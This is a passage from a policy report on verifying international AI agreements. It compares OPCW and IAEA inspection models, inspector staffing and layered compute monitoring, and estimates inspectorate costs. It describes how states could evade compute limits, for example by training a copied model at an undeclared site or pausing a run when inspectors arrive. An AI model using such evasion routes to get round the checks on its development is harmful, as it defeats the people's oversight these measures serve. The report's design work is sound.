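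The convention also contains the most forceful inspection right in any major arms treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification and that the suspected state can't refuse it. But the 12 hours cover only the time until the team reaches the country. The host then has up to 108 more hours to let the team inside the perimeter, so the full delay can be five days. Inspectors can often still find traces of chemicals after that long, but they might not find traces of a computation.

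No member of the OPCW has ever requested a challenge inspection, probably for political reasons. A request is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and may have revealed an intelligence source. The accuser can also expect a request in return. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) illustrates this reluctance with the example of Ukraine, where the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

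An AI agreement should allow inspections that don't depend on one rival accusing another. The inspectorate's staff could order a follow-up visit when records disagree. The parties could also set a yearly quota of short-notice visits, as the United States and Russia did under the New START treaty, which allowed 18 a year. Because these visits would happen anyway, nobody has to justify them by accusing another party.

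### Which nuclear tools transfer

Krawec assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools individually, whereas critics often dismiss an "IAEA for AI" because the technologies differ. For each tool, she considers how hard an AI version would be to build, whether it would require several governments, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's feasibility rating | Reason |
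|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of news, trade, scientific and other public material | A shared, tagged database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High | Researchers can build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which states report more than they must | Developers publish incidents, results of attempts to break safeguards, and their part in outside audits | Medium | Companies already publish some of this but could stop |
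| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, memory and cooling | Low | No international body can demand it |

The database would be worth building even if governments never agree on inspections. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day and labels each with the country and facility concerned. A program ranks the items by relevance, and analysts confirm or discard them, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. An AI version would be incomplete, but a later inspectorate could use it to decide where to look first.

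Krawec's ratings depend mostly on consent. The tool she rates highest requires no consent, while the one she rates lowest is technically simple, little more than an inventory. This suggests that many of the difficulties in copying the IAEA are political, at least for checks on paper.

The physical tools are harder to transfer. A seal on a server rack could show that nobody had opened the rack since the last visit, but the operator could change the software without touching the seal. A camera would record people and machines entering and leaving a hall, but not what the machines computed. Swabbing for particles has no counterpart, so an AI inspector at an empty building would have to find and question former employees.

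### An agency with the power to search

The most ambitious design for an AI inspectorate is in the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. The treaty would restrict large training runs, big computing clusters and some kinds of research, and would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify compliance.

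All members would meet at least once a year to set policy and approve the budget. A 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A permanent staff under a director-general would track chips, check how operators use them, and enforce the controls on research.

The director-general could lower a compute threshold or widen the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible way to keep up with the pace of AI, but it would also let one official make an ongoing line of research a treaty violation overnight, though only for a month without the council's approval.

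The council would approve challenge inspections by majority vote, and no member would have a veto. If all 15 members voted, eight would be enough, so the ten elected states could order a search in the United States or China over the objections of all five permanent members. At the OPCW, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote to stop it. That rule is better for the accuser, who needs no allies. Under the AI treaty, a state could block a search by preventing a majority from voting for it, and a great power could probably do that with aid, threats or trade.

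The controls on research would be the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* observes that research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Its proposals include international warrants to search property, files and computers, approved by a judge the host country has agreed to. It argues that international inspectors would avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by a foreign authority. The draft treaty would also benefit from a judge, because it lets a political council alone decide whose buildings to search.

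The current American government would not sign anything like this. A smaller agreement could still include some of the same features, particularly the temporary power to adjust a threshold.

### Who should the inspectors be?

The United States and the Soviet Union chose to inspect each other. Under START I, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 1994, each side made routine and short-notice visits. At certain facilities, inspectors kept watch around the clock and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or another item the treaty limited. New START, which followed in 2011, dropped the constant watch at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues think this may have been because it was expensive and the two sides trusted each other more by then.

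A great advantage of reciprocal inspection is that each government trusts its own inspectors. Reciprocal inspection also needs no new organisation, but it stops when relations break down, which is when both sides need it most. Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. The treaty expired without a successor in February 2026, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records.

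Reciprocal inspection would put more secrets at risk in AI than it did with missiles. A Chinese engineer who spent a week in an American laboratory might learn how to train a better model, while a Russian officer who inspected an American missile learned only how many warheads it carried. If one side is ahead, it also has more to lose from every visit.

Even so, the United States and China may be willing to open some sensitive sites to each other. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pressing for visits to nuclear sites. According to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*, the Chinese side raised the idea first, and the talks have covered American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The talks are informal and have produced no agreement. Such visits would let each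 side see part of a closely guarded site without giving it a right to inspect.

Third countries could send the inspectors instead, and the Lowy Institute article makes this case for Australia. A country with its own frontier laboratories might treat them leniently or use an inspection to spy on their competitors, whereas a country without any has less reason to do either. Australia also has experience from its 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban treaty, the third most of any country. The article concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral, so it recommends Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body. That is probably the right role for most third countries, partly because a great power could more easily pressure a small state acting alone.

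An international staff could draw on many such countries and would survive a dispute between two members. But it would take longer to set up and would have to recruit people who understand frontier AI, most of whom work, or want to work, for the companies they would inspect. The inspectorate could bar inspectors from joining a developer for some years after they leave, but it would then have to pay them enough to accept that restriction.

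| Inspectors | Would rivals trust the finding? | Would secrets be safe? | How quickly could they arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International staff | Probably, if neither rival's nationals inspect the other | Moderately; many people handle the information, but few have a use for it | Quickly once a treaty gives a right of entry, which could take years |
| Rivals inspecting each other | Yes, each for its own findings; other countries have to take their word | Poorly, since the visitor is the main competitor | Quickly while relations are good, and not at all if either side suspends |
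| Teams from third countries | Partly; few countries look neutral to both sides | Fairly well if the country has no frontier developer | Fairly quickly for a pilot by invitation |

The best choice for a multilateral agreement is an international inspection staff recruited mainly from countries without frontier developers. For a deal between the United States and China alone, reciprocal visits seem more likely, because neither government would need to persuade anyone else. The two could still ask a third country's team to inspect the most sensitive rooms.

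### The objection that software is different

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) sets out a common objection to AI inspections. Arms inspectors had equipment that could tell types of missile apart by the neutrons they emitted. AI inspectors have no comparable instrument that can detect a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts generally accept.

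Inspectors cannot reliably judge whether a model is dangerous, but they could check that an AI developer used no more than an agreed number of chips, stayed below a compute threshold and kept its alarms switched on. IAEA inspectors do a similar job when they establish whether eight kilograms of plutonium are where the state reported them, and they leave governments to judge the state's intentions. Negotiators should avoid an agreement that requires every model to be "safe", because it would be impossible to verify with current methods.

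Even a compute threshold is harder to check than a quantity of plutonium. In a 2025 study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that no single method of checking has to be reliable, because a state that wanted to cheat would have to get past all six largely independent layers. One layer uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

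An example with invented figures shows what layers can and cannot do. Suppose that in a given year each of the six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a real breach and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest state.

| Inspectors act when | Chance of noticing a breach | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer raises an alarm | 88% | 26% |
| At least two layers raise alarms | 58% | 3% |

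If inspectors acted on every alarm, they would catch most breaches but also suspect about one honest state in four each year. If they waited for a second alarm, they would avoid almost all false alarms but lose a third of the detections. A reasonable compromise is to request records after one alarm and visit after two. These figures assume that the layers of monitoring fail independently. If the same company made the chips and both monitoring devices, a single hidden flaw could disable three layers at once.

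Baker and colleagues acknowledge that most of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it. One difficulty is that a monitoring device contains a processor, and neither the United States nor China would trust one made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to get round this by monitoring a whole cluster's connection to the outside world instead of individual chips. The record of what goes in and out still has to be matched with what the chips did in between.

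Better instruments at known sites would not reveal undeclared ones. A state could copy a finished model to a place that nobody inspects and train it further there, which may need far less compute than making a new model. Under older arms control treaties, informants have often supplied the decisive information. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspectors. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found violations. AI inspectors may likewise be most useful for confirming what others have reported.

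Trials could begin before any treaty. Australia has 160 data centres, and the Lowy Institute article suggests that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring equipment and give researchers access. Two or three countries could run such pilots together and invite specialists to try to falsify the equipment's readings.

### Where inspection belongs, and when to do without it

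| Task | Placement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites under domestic law | The national agency | Other governments begin to rely on the findings for their own security |
| Checking declared sites against an international limit | Independent international staff with a standing right of entry, under managed access | The limit is a bilateral one and the two rivals prefer to inspect each other |
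| Visiting a suspected undeclared site | The same staff, with a judge's approval and without waiting for a state to make an accusation | States refuse to open unlisted places; satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers are then the only checks |
| Collecting public information about possible violations | Independent researchers, with a small secretariat to share the results | The evidence comes from intelligence services that won't share it |

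An inspectorate has no purpose until governments agree on something to inspect, and the leading governments have not yet done so. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the US-China dialogue as an arms control negotiation over limits on model development. Incident channels and shared tests will be enough, without an inspectorate, if the dialogue leads only to an exchange of information.

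Inspectors would also have little to do if the United States or China did not join a limit. They would be almost as ineffective if nobody punished the violations they found. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding it in violation, but Russia protected it from stronger measures in the UN Security Council. By the deterrence condition, a state that expects such protection has little reason to fear detection.

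If managed access failed, an inspector could carry a leading developer's methods to its rivals and speed up the competition that the agreement was supposed to slow. Governments should therefore test managed access at volunteer sites first, and keep international inspectors out of the most sensitive laboratories if managed access can't protect the secrets there.

There would be no case for an inspectorate if a dangerous model needed only a few hundred chips. That many chips could fit in an office building, and inspectors can't search every office building, so a state that relied on inspections would overestimate its safety.

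## What each division of the work would cost

An inspectorate for about a hundred data centres would probably cost no more than Britain reportedly spends on its AI institute. National agencies would together cost much more, but a network body looks cheaper than it is because most of the agencies' spending never appears in an international budget.

### Who does what

| Function | Network only | Network with state audits | Network with an inspectorate | Single agency |
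|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Independent scientists whom national agencies support, with a small secretariat | As network only | As network only | The agency's own scientists |
| Standard-setting | National agencies draft together, and each applies the result at home | As network only, and auditors check how each state applies it | As network only | The agency drafts the standards and applies them to companies |
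| Evaluation sharing | National agencies test models and exchange results | As network only, and auditors check how agencies test | As network only | The agency tests every model |
| Incident reporting | National contact points and investigators | As network only, and auditors check that the contact points work | As network only | The agency receives reports and investigates |
| Compute accounting | National agencies keep the accounts and check them | As network only, and auditors check the national accounting system | National agencies keep the accounts, and international staff check them | The agency keeps the accounts and checks them |
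| On-site verification | National agencies inspect sites in their own countries | As network only, and auditors read the inspection files | International staff inspect sites | The agency inspects sites |

Under all four divisions, governments negotiate thresholds and companies have to notice their own incidents. In a network with an inspectorate, national agencies also continue to inspect companies under domestic law. That division doesn't include state audits, but governments could add them at little cost.

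### What existing bodies spend

The IAEA's member states allotted €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39% of the operating budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). In 2023, the IAEA spent €162 million on safeguards from its regular budget and €28 million from other sources, and it had 848 safeguards staff. Only about 275 of the around 870 safeguards staff in 2022 were inspectors, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022).

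The chemical weapons inspectorate has a 2026 budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification, according to OPCW (2025). Its members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) describes 241 as the established number before the pandemic.

Audits and reports need far fewer people. ICAO has at most 123 auditors for about 100 audit activities in three years, and the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report has 14 staff. But staff counts like these leave out work that others pay for, such as the time of officials whom governments lend to the Financial Action Task Force.

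Delo puts the annual budgets of the national AI institutes at nearly $90 million in Britain and $15 million in the United States. These figures come from the press rather than official accounts, and they may not cover the same things. If they are roughly right, the American institute has about a sixth of the British institute's money and far more models to test. Delo cites the Stanford AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers last year and one from a British developer.

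The estimates below are illustrative calculations based on stated assumptions, not published budgets. They treat one dollar as equal to one euro, as the IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* does.

### How many inspectors?

Suppose there are 100 declared sites, about as many as Epoch AI has mapped. Four inspectors visit each site four times a year and stay for three days:

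100 sites × 4 visits × 3 days × 4 inspectors = 4,800 inspector-days

If each inspector spends 150 days a year in the field, 32 inspectors are enough.

The IAEA's record suggests that 150 days is optimistic. It reports over 275 inspectors and more than 14,000 days in the field, or about 52 days each. At that rate the same visits would take 92 inspectors. Nuclear inspectors presumably spend much of their remaining time preparing visits, analysing results, travelling and training.

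An AI inspectorate might do better because most of the large sites are in the United States, and inspectors stationed there could drive to many of them. But they might need more desk time to review the logs they bring back. The estimates therefore use 150 days for the low end of the range and 52 for the high end.

Each AI site would receive 48 inspector-days a year under this plan, more than four times the IAEA's average. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field across 1,367 facilities and other locations, or between ten and eleven days for each. The number varies widely by site, and a plant that handles plutonium gets far more attention than a university laboratory.

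### From inspectors to a full budget

An inspectorate also needs analysts, technicians, lawyers and computer security staff. One way to include them is to divide everything the IAEA spent on safeguards in 2023 by its field days:

€190 million ÷ 14,302 ≈ €13,300 per field day

On this basis, 4,800 inspector-days would cost about €64 million and occupy about 285 staff, including the 92 inspectors.

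The low estimate uses the IAEA's spending per employee, about €224,000, and its ratio of about three employees to each inspector. With 32 inspectors, that comes to about 99 staff and €22 million. The two estimates differ only in how many days each inspector spends in the field.

Equipment would be an additional cost. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other assets, which cost over €259 million, or roughly €190,000 for each facility or location. Monitoring devices for AI would be new, so it seems prudent to budget €1 million per site and replace everything after five years, which comes to €20 million a year for 100 sites. This estimate may count some equipment twice, because the IAEA's annual spending already includes some of its equipment costs.

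Inspectors would also need secure computers to store the records and repeat short stretches of training. An allowance of €10 million a year would pay for about 570 advanced chips running continuously, at an assumed price of €2 an hour each.

| Declared sites | Inspectors | Staff costs | Equipment | Secure computing | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10–28 | €7–19m | €6m | €10m | €23–35m |
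| 100 | 32–92 | €22–64m | €20m | €10m | €52–94m |
| 300 | 96–277 | €66–191m | €60m | €10m | €136–261m |

The OPCW's budget allows a rough check on the high estimate. Its 2026 verification spending comes to about €158,000 for each of the 210 industry inspections. A three-day visit by four AI inspectors would cost about €159,000 at the IAEA's rate, excluding equipment and computing. The close match is partly luck, because the OPCW's verification money also pays for other work and its inspections vary in size. Still, it suggests the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

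With 300 sites, the plan would need 14,400 inspector-days, slightly more than the IAEA used for all the world's safeguarded nuclear facilities in 2023. The cost therefore depends heavily on which sites are included. If negotiators lowered the minimum size from 100 megawatts to ten, there could be more than a thousand sites, and visiting all of them quarterly would be unrealistic.

### What would resident inspectors add?

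Residents are inspectors who work at a site permanently. If two were on duty every day, each site would need 730 inspector-days a year. Residents travel little, so each could perhaps work 200 days a year on site. At that rate, a hundred sites would need 365 residents.

Support staff are harder to estimate. The low figures are based on one support employee for every two residents, and the high figures are based on the IAEA's ratio of staff to inspectors. With equipment and computing as before, residents would cost €53–92 million a year at 30 sites, €153–282 million at 100 and €438–827 million at 300.

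Extra inspector presence mainly helps catch undeclared training. Suppose an operator starts a 29-day run on a random day, without knowing when inspectors will come.

| Presence at each of 100 sites | Chance that an inspector is there at some point during the run | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four visits a year | 34% | €52–94m |
| Eight visits a year | 68% | €74–158m |
| Two residents every day | 100% | €153–282m |

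The percentages assume that visits are at least a month apart. They overstate what inspectors would detect, because an inspector on site may not recognise the run and an operator can pause it when a team arrives. Monitoring devices, if they worked reliably, would cover every day at an annual cost of a fifth of the equipment's purchase price. The IAEA already relies heavily on this approach. In 2023 it had 1,376 cameras and received data remotely from 165 facilities.

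Resident inspectors at every site would therefore be poor value. Placing them only at the ten largest sites would be a reasonable precaution while the monitoring devices are unproven, and would add about €10–19 million to the cost of ordinary visits.

### National staff cost more than the inspectorate

Suppose 20 countries take part, and five of them host frontier developers. Each of those five employs 100 people on the six functions and each of the other 15 employs 20, for a total of 800. If a national employee costs as much as an IAEA one, the 800 would cost €179 million a year.

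One hundred people would cost about €22 million, between the reported American and British budgets. The national total would fall to about €142 million if all five host countries spent at the American level, and rise to about €517 million if they spent at the British level. The difference between these totals is several times the cost of an inspectorate for 100 sites.

The international part of each division needs a few more assumptions:

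- A secretariat has 20 to 40 staff. They support the scientific reports and standards meetings, run the directory of test results and match chip transfers between countries.
- Auditors visit the five host countries every year and the others every three years, making ten audits a year. Six auditors spend ten days on each, and the audited government uses two person-years to prepare for it and follow it up.
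- At each site inspection, two national officials accompany the team for three days and spend three more preparing.
- A single agency hires 300 people to take over the secretariat's work and much of what national agencies do, and it also pays for the same site inspections as an inspectorate. Governments respond by cutting anything from none to half of their 800 posts.

| Division | National cost | International cost | Total per year |
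|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | €179m | €4.5–9m | €184–188m |
| Network with state audits | €184m | €7–17m | €191–201m |
| Network with an inspectorate | €185m | €57–103m | €241–287m |
| Single agency | €95–185m | €119–161m | €214–346m |

With national staff included, an inspectorate would cost roughly 30% to 50% more than a network. A finance ministry that compared only the international costs would conclude that it cost at least six times as much, because national budgets cover more than 95% of the cost of a network-only division.

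State audits are inexpensive on these figures. The international team costs €3–8 million a year and employs 12 to 36 people, including support staff. The audited governments spend about €4.5 million more in total.

Adding an inspectorate to the network would cost €57–99 million, or €3–5 million for each of the 20 countries if they shared the bill equally. In practice, rich countries would pay most of it. Companies would also have to pay data centre staff to find records and accompany inspectors. The table excludes this expense, as well as the income a company loses if inspectors ask it to stop a profitable machine for a day.

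### What could change the ranking?

The first three divisions rank in the same order by cost whatever the staff cost, because the second and third each add something to a network without removing anything. State audits would cost more than inspections only if there were very few sites.

| Change in assumption | Effect on yearly cost | Does the order change? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors spend 52 days a year in the field instead of 150 | +€42m | No |
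| Specialist pay raises the inspectorate's staff costs by half | +€11–32m | No |
| Each three-day visit also takes two days of travel | +€15–43m | No |
| Inspectors visit 300 sites instead of 100 | +€84–168m | No |
| Governments keep all their posts when a single agency opens, instead of cutting half | +€90m for the single agency | Yes |

The cost ranking depends most on how many national staff a single agency would replace. A single agency would cost about €27–31 million a year less than a network with an inspectorate if governments cut half their posts, but about €60 million a year more if they cut none. The two would cost the same if governments cut 260 to 280 posts, about a third of the total.

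Governments would probably cut fewer staff. Each would still need people to advise ministers, apply domestic law, answer the agency's questions and warn hospitals or power companies about an incident. Nuclear safeguards offer some evidence for this. The IAEA says its effectiveness depends largely on national and regional accounting systems, and in the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states in safeguards. A government that distrusted the agency might hire extra staff to check its work.

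The cost of a missed breach could change the ranking much more. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a state breaches a limit, an inspectorate raises the chance of detection from 5% to 30%, and other governments can prevent the harm if they find out in time. The inspectorate would then prevent the harm in 2.5% of years, so its extra €57–99 million a year would be worth paying if the harm exceeded about €2.3–4 billion. If inspections deterred the breach altogether, the threshold would fall to about €0.6–1 billion.

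These probabilities are invented, and the result is very sensitive to them. With a 1% chance of a breach, the harm would have to be ten times as large. A more precise staffing estimate won't settle how much to spend on inspection, because people disagree about how much harm a hidden training run could do. Someone who thinks it could lead to a catastrophe will consider even resident inspectors cheap, while someone who expects a slightly better chatbot won't want to pay for a single visit.

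### Costs that are not in the budget

| Cost | Network only | Network with state audits | Network with an inspectorate | Single agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate testing | High, unless agencies accept each other's results | Lower, if audits help agencies trust each other | As network only | Low |
| Delay before work begins | Months | Perhaps a year or two | Years for inspections; months for the rest | Years |
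| Exposure of secrets | Many small collections | Slightly more, from regulators' files | National collections and an international one | One very large collection |
| Missed breaches | Most, if a state is cheating | Fewer lax regulators, but few hidden runs found | Fewer at declared sites | Fewer at declared sites |

Duplicate testing mainly wastes the time of scarce specialists. Suppose ten people need six weeks to evaluate a model. If ten agencies each test the same 12 models, they use 180 person-years. If the home agency tests each model and a foreign agency repeats a quarter of the tests, they use about 23. The difference would cost around €35 million a year. It is not included in the estimate of 800 national posts, which is based on agencies already avoiding this duplication. Agencies can avoid it by recognising each other's results, without creating a single agency.

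Delay is worst under a single agency, because even its least controversial functions might have to wait for the negotiations over inspections. Once it was running, the agency could also slow urgent warnings by adding a step between the company and the victim.

A network can also provide routine information faster. Krawec points out that states under the Additional Protocol make formal declarations once a year but can send voluntary reports every quarter or month. National agencies could agree to monthly reports on chip transfers now, and an inspectorate created later could use them to choose which sites to visit.

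The trade-off with secrets is between how often leaks happen and how many countries each one exposes. If each of 20 national agencies holds only its own country's secrets and has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will leak. With a single inspectorate that has the same 1% risk, leaks would be rarer, but one could expose all 20 countries. The expected number of countries affected is the same either way, 0.2 a year. Most security services would probably prefer the smaller leaks, particularly if they trust their own agency more than everyone else's.

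An inspectorate would hold a collection of sensitive information in addition to those held by national agencies. Managed access would keep it small, but the inspectorate would still have to pay to protect it. The OPCW is putting €1.75 million into a special fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and physical security, partly to finish improvements prompted by demonstrators who forced their way into its headquarters in 2021. An AI inspectorate would be a more attractive target for spies than the OPCW, so the €10 million allowance for secure computing could well be too low.

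The main argument against relying on a network alone, with or without state audits, is that it would miss some breaches. But the 30% in the example applies only to breaches that leave evidence at a declared site. If an inspectorate led governments to stop looking for other breaches, it could reduce the overall chance of detection.

### When governments pay late

An international budget can also fall short because member states do not always pay on time. The EU complained that €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular contributions for 2025 were still outstanding, nearly a third of what members owed. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears in November 2025.

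A funding shortage like the IAEA's would badly damage an AI inspectorate. It could hardly switch off the monitoring equipment or stop protecting its computers, so most of the cuts would have to come from staff and visits. If a third of the money for the 100-site plan did not arrive, visits would fall by about half on the high estimate and by nearly four-fifths on the low one.

A few large contributors could therefore weaken inspections without leaving the agreement or openly refusing a visit. This is a particular risk if the United States or China pays a large share. A reserve covering six months of spending, about €26–47 million, would give the inspectorate time to find other donors. The OPCW's reserve is smaller relative to its budget, with a target of €8–9 million against about €83 million.

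A budget freeze does similar damage more slowly. The IAEA's member states agreed on zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, which left the budget 3.8% a year below the secretariat's original proposal. The agency's workload is rising slightly, from 3,136 verifications at 1,367 facilities and locations in 2023 to over 3,150 at more than 1,380 in 2024.

The number of large AI sites may grow much faster than that. Suppose an inspectorate starts with 100 sites and €94 million, and the number of sites triples while the budget stays the same. Equipment and computing would then take €70 million, leaving enough for about 150 visits a year, or one per site every two years. Negotiators should link the budget to the number of declared sites, or let the inspectorate charge operators a fee for each site. A fee would be easier to collect than government contributions, but the inspectorate would have to ensure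 that operators couldn't withhold it after a bad finding.

### Build it now or add it later?

One clear advantage of building an inspectorate early is that engineers can design data centres for inspection. Under what it calls "safeguards by design", the IAEA works with member states to find savings early in the design of new types of reactor, when the layout is still easy to change. For a data centre, the equivalent might be a locked cabinet for monitoring devices and a place to connect them to the network.

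Adding these later costs more because technicians have to work around running machines. Nobody has published a price, but if retrofitting added €1 million per site, waiting would add a one-time cost of €100 million for 100 sites. An idle inspectorate costs €52–94 million a year, so building the inspectorate at the start is cheaper only if governments expect to agree on a limit within about one to two years. That looks unlikely after the American president's statement in Shenzhen.

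Equipment also has to be replaced as it ages. If governments bought monitoring devices now but only agreed on a limit five years later, the first set would be due for replacement before anyone had used it. The IAEA already expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its assets will cost more than it has historically received for doing so.

Waiting for an agreement before doing anything would delay inspections, because inspectors take time to train. The IAEA's introductory course lasts six months, and the most recent groups had 11 inspectors each. If courses of that size ran one after another, training 32 inspectors would take a year and a half, and training 92 would take four and a half years. Running several courses at once would be quicker, but trainees need real sites to practise on. The IAEA depends heavily on member states to lend nuclear facilities and staff for its courses, and an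 AI inspectorate would need companies or governments to lend data centres.

Rules for protecting information also take time to negotiate. The IAEA's board approved the agency's current system for protecting confidential safeguards information in 1997, when the Additional Protocol widened the range of information that states had to provide. An AI inspectorate that later gained wider powers would probably have to renegotiate its confidentiality rules.

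A small preparatory team would avoid most of these delays. Twenty people would cost about €4.5 million a year, and equipment for five volunteer sites would add a one-off €5 million. The five-year total would be about €27 million, compared with €260–470 million for a full inspectorate, which would have nothing to inspect during that time. The team could write the training course, try out managed access and publish a specification for inspection-ready data centres. If the specification halved the later cost of retrofitting, it would save €50 million, which is more than the team's total cost.

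The team could be part of a network's secretariat, and it wouldn't need a right of entry until governments had agreed on a limit. If it found that some of the monitoring doesn't work, governments would have spent €27 million but avoided building an inspectorate that depended on that monitoring.
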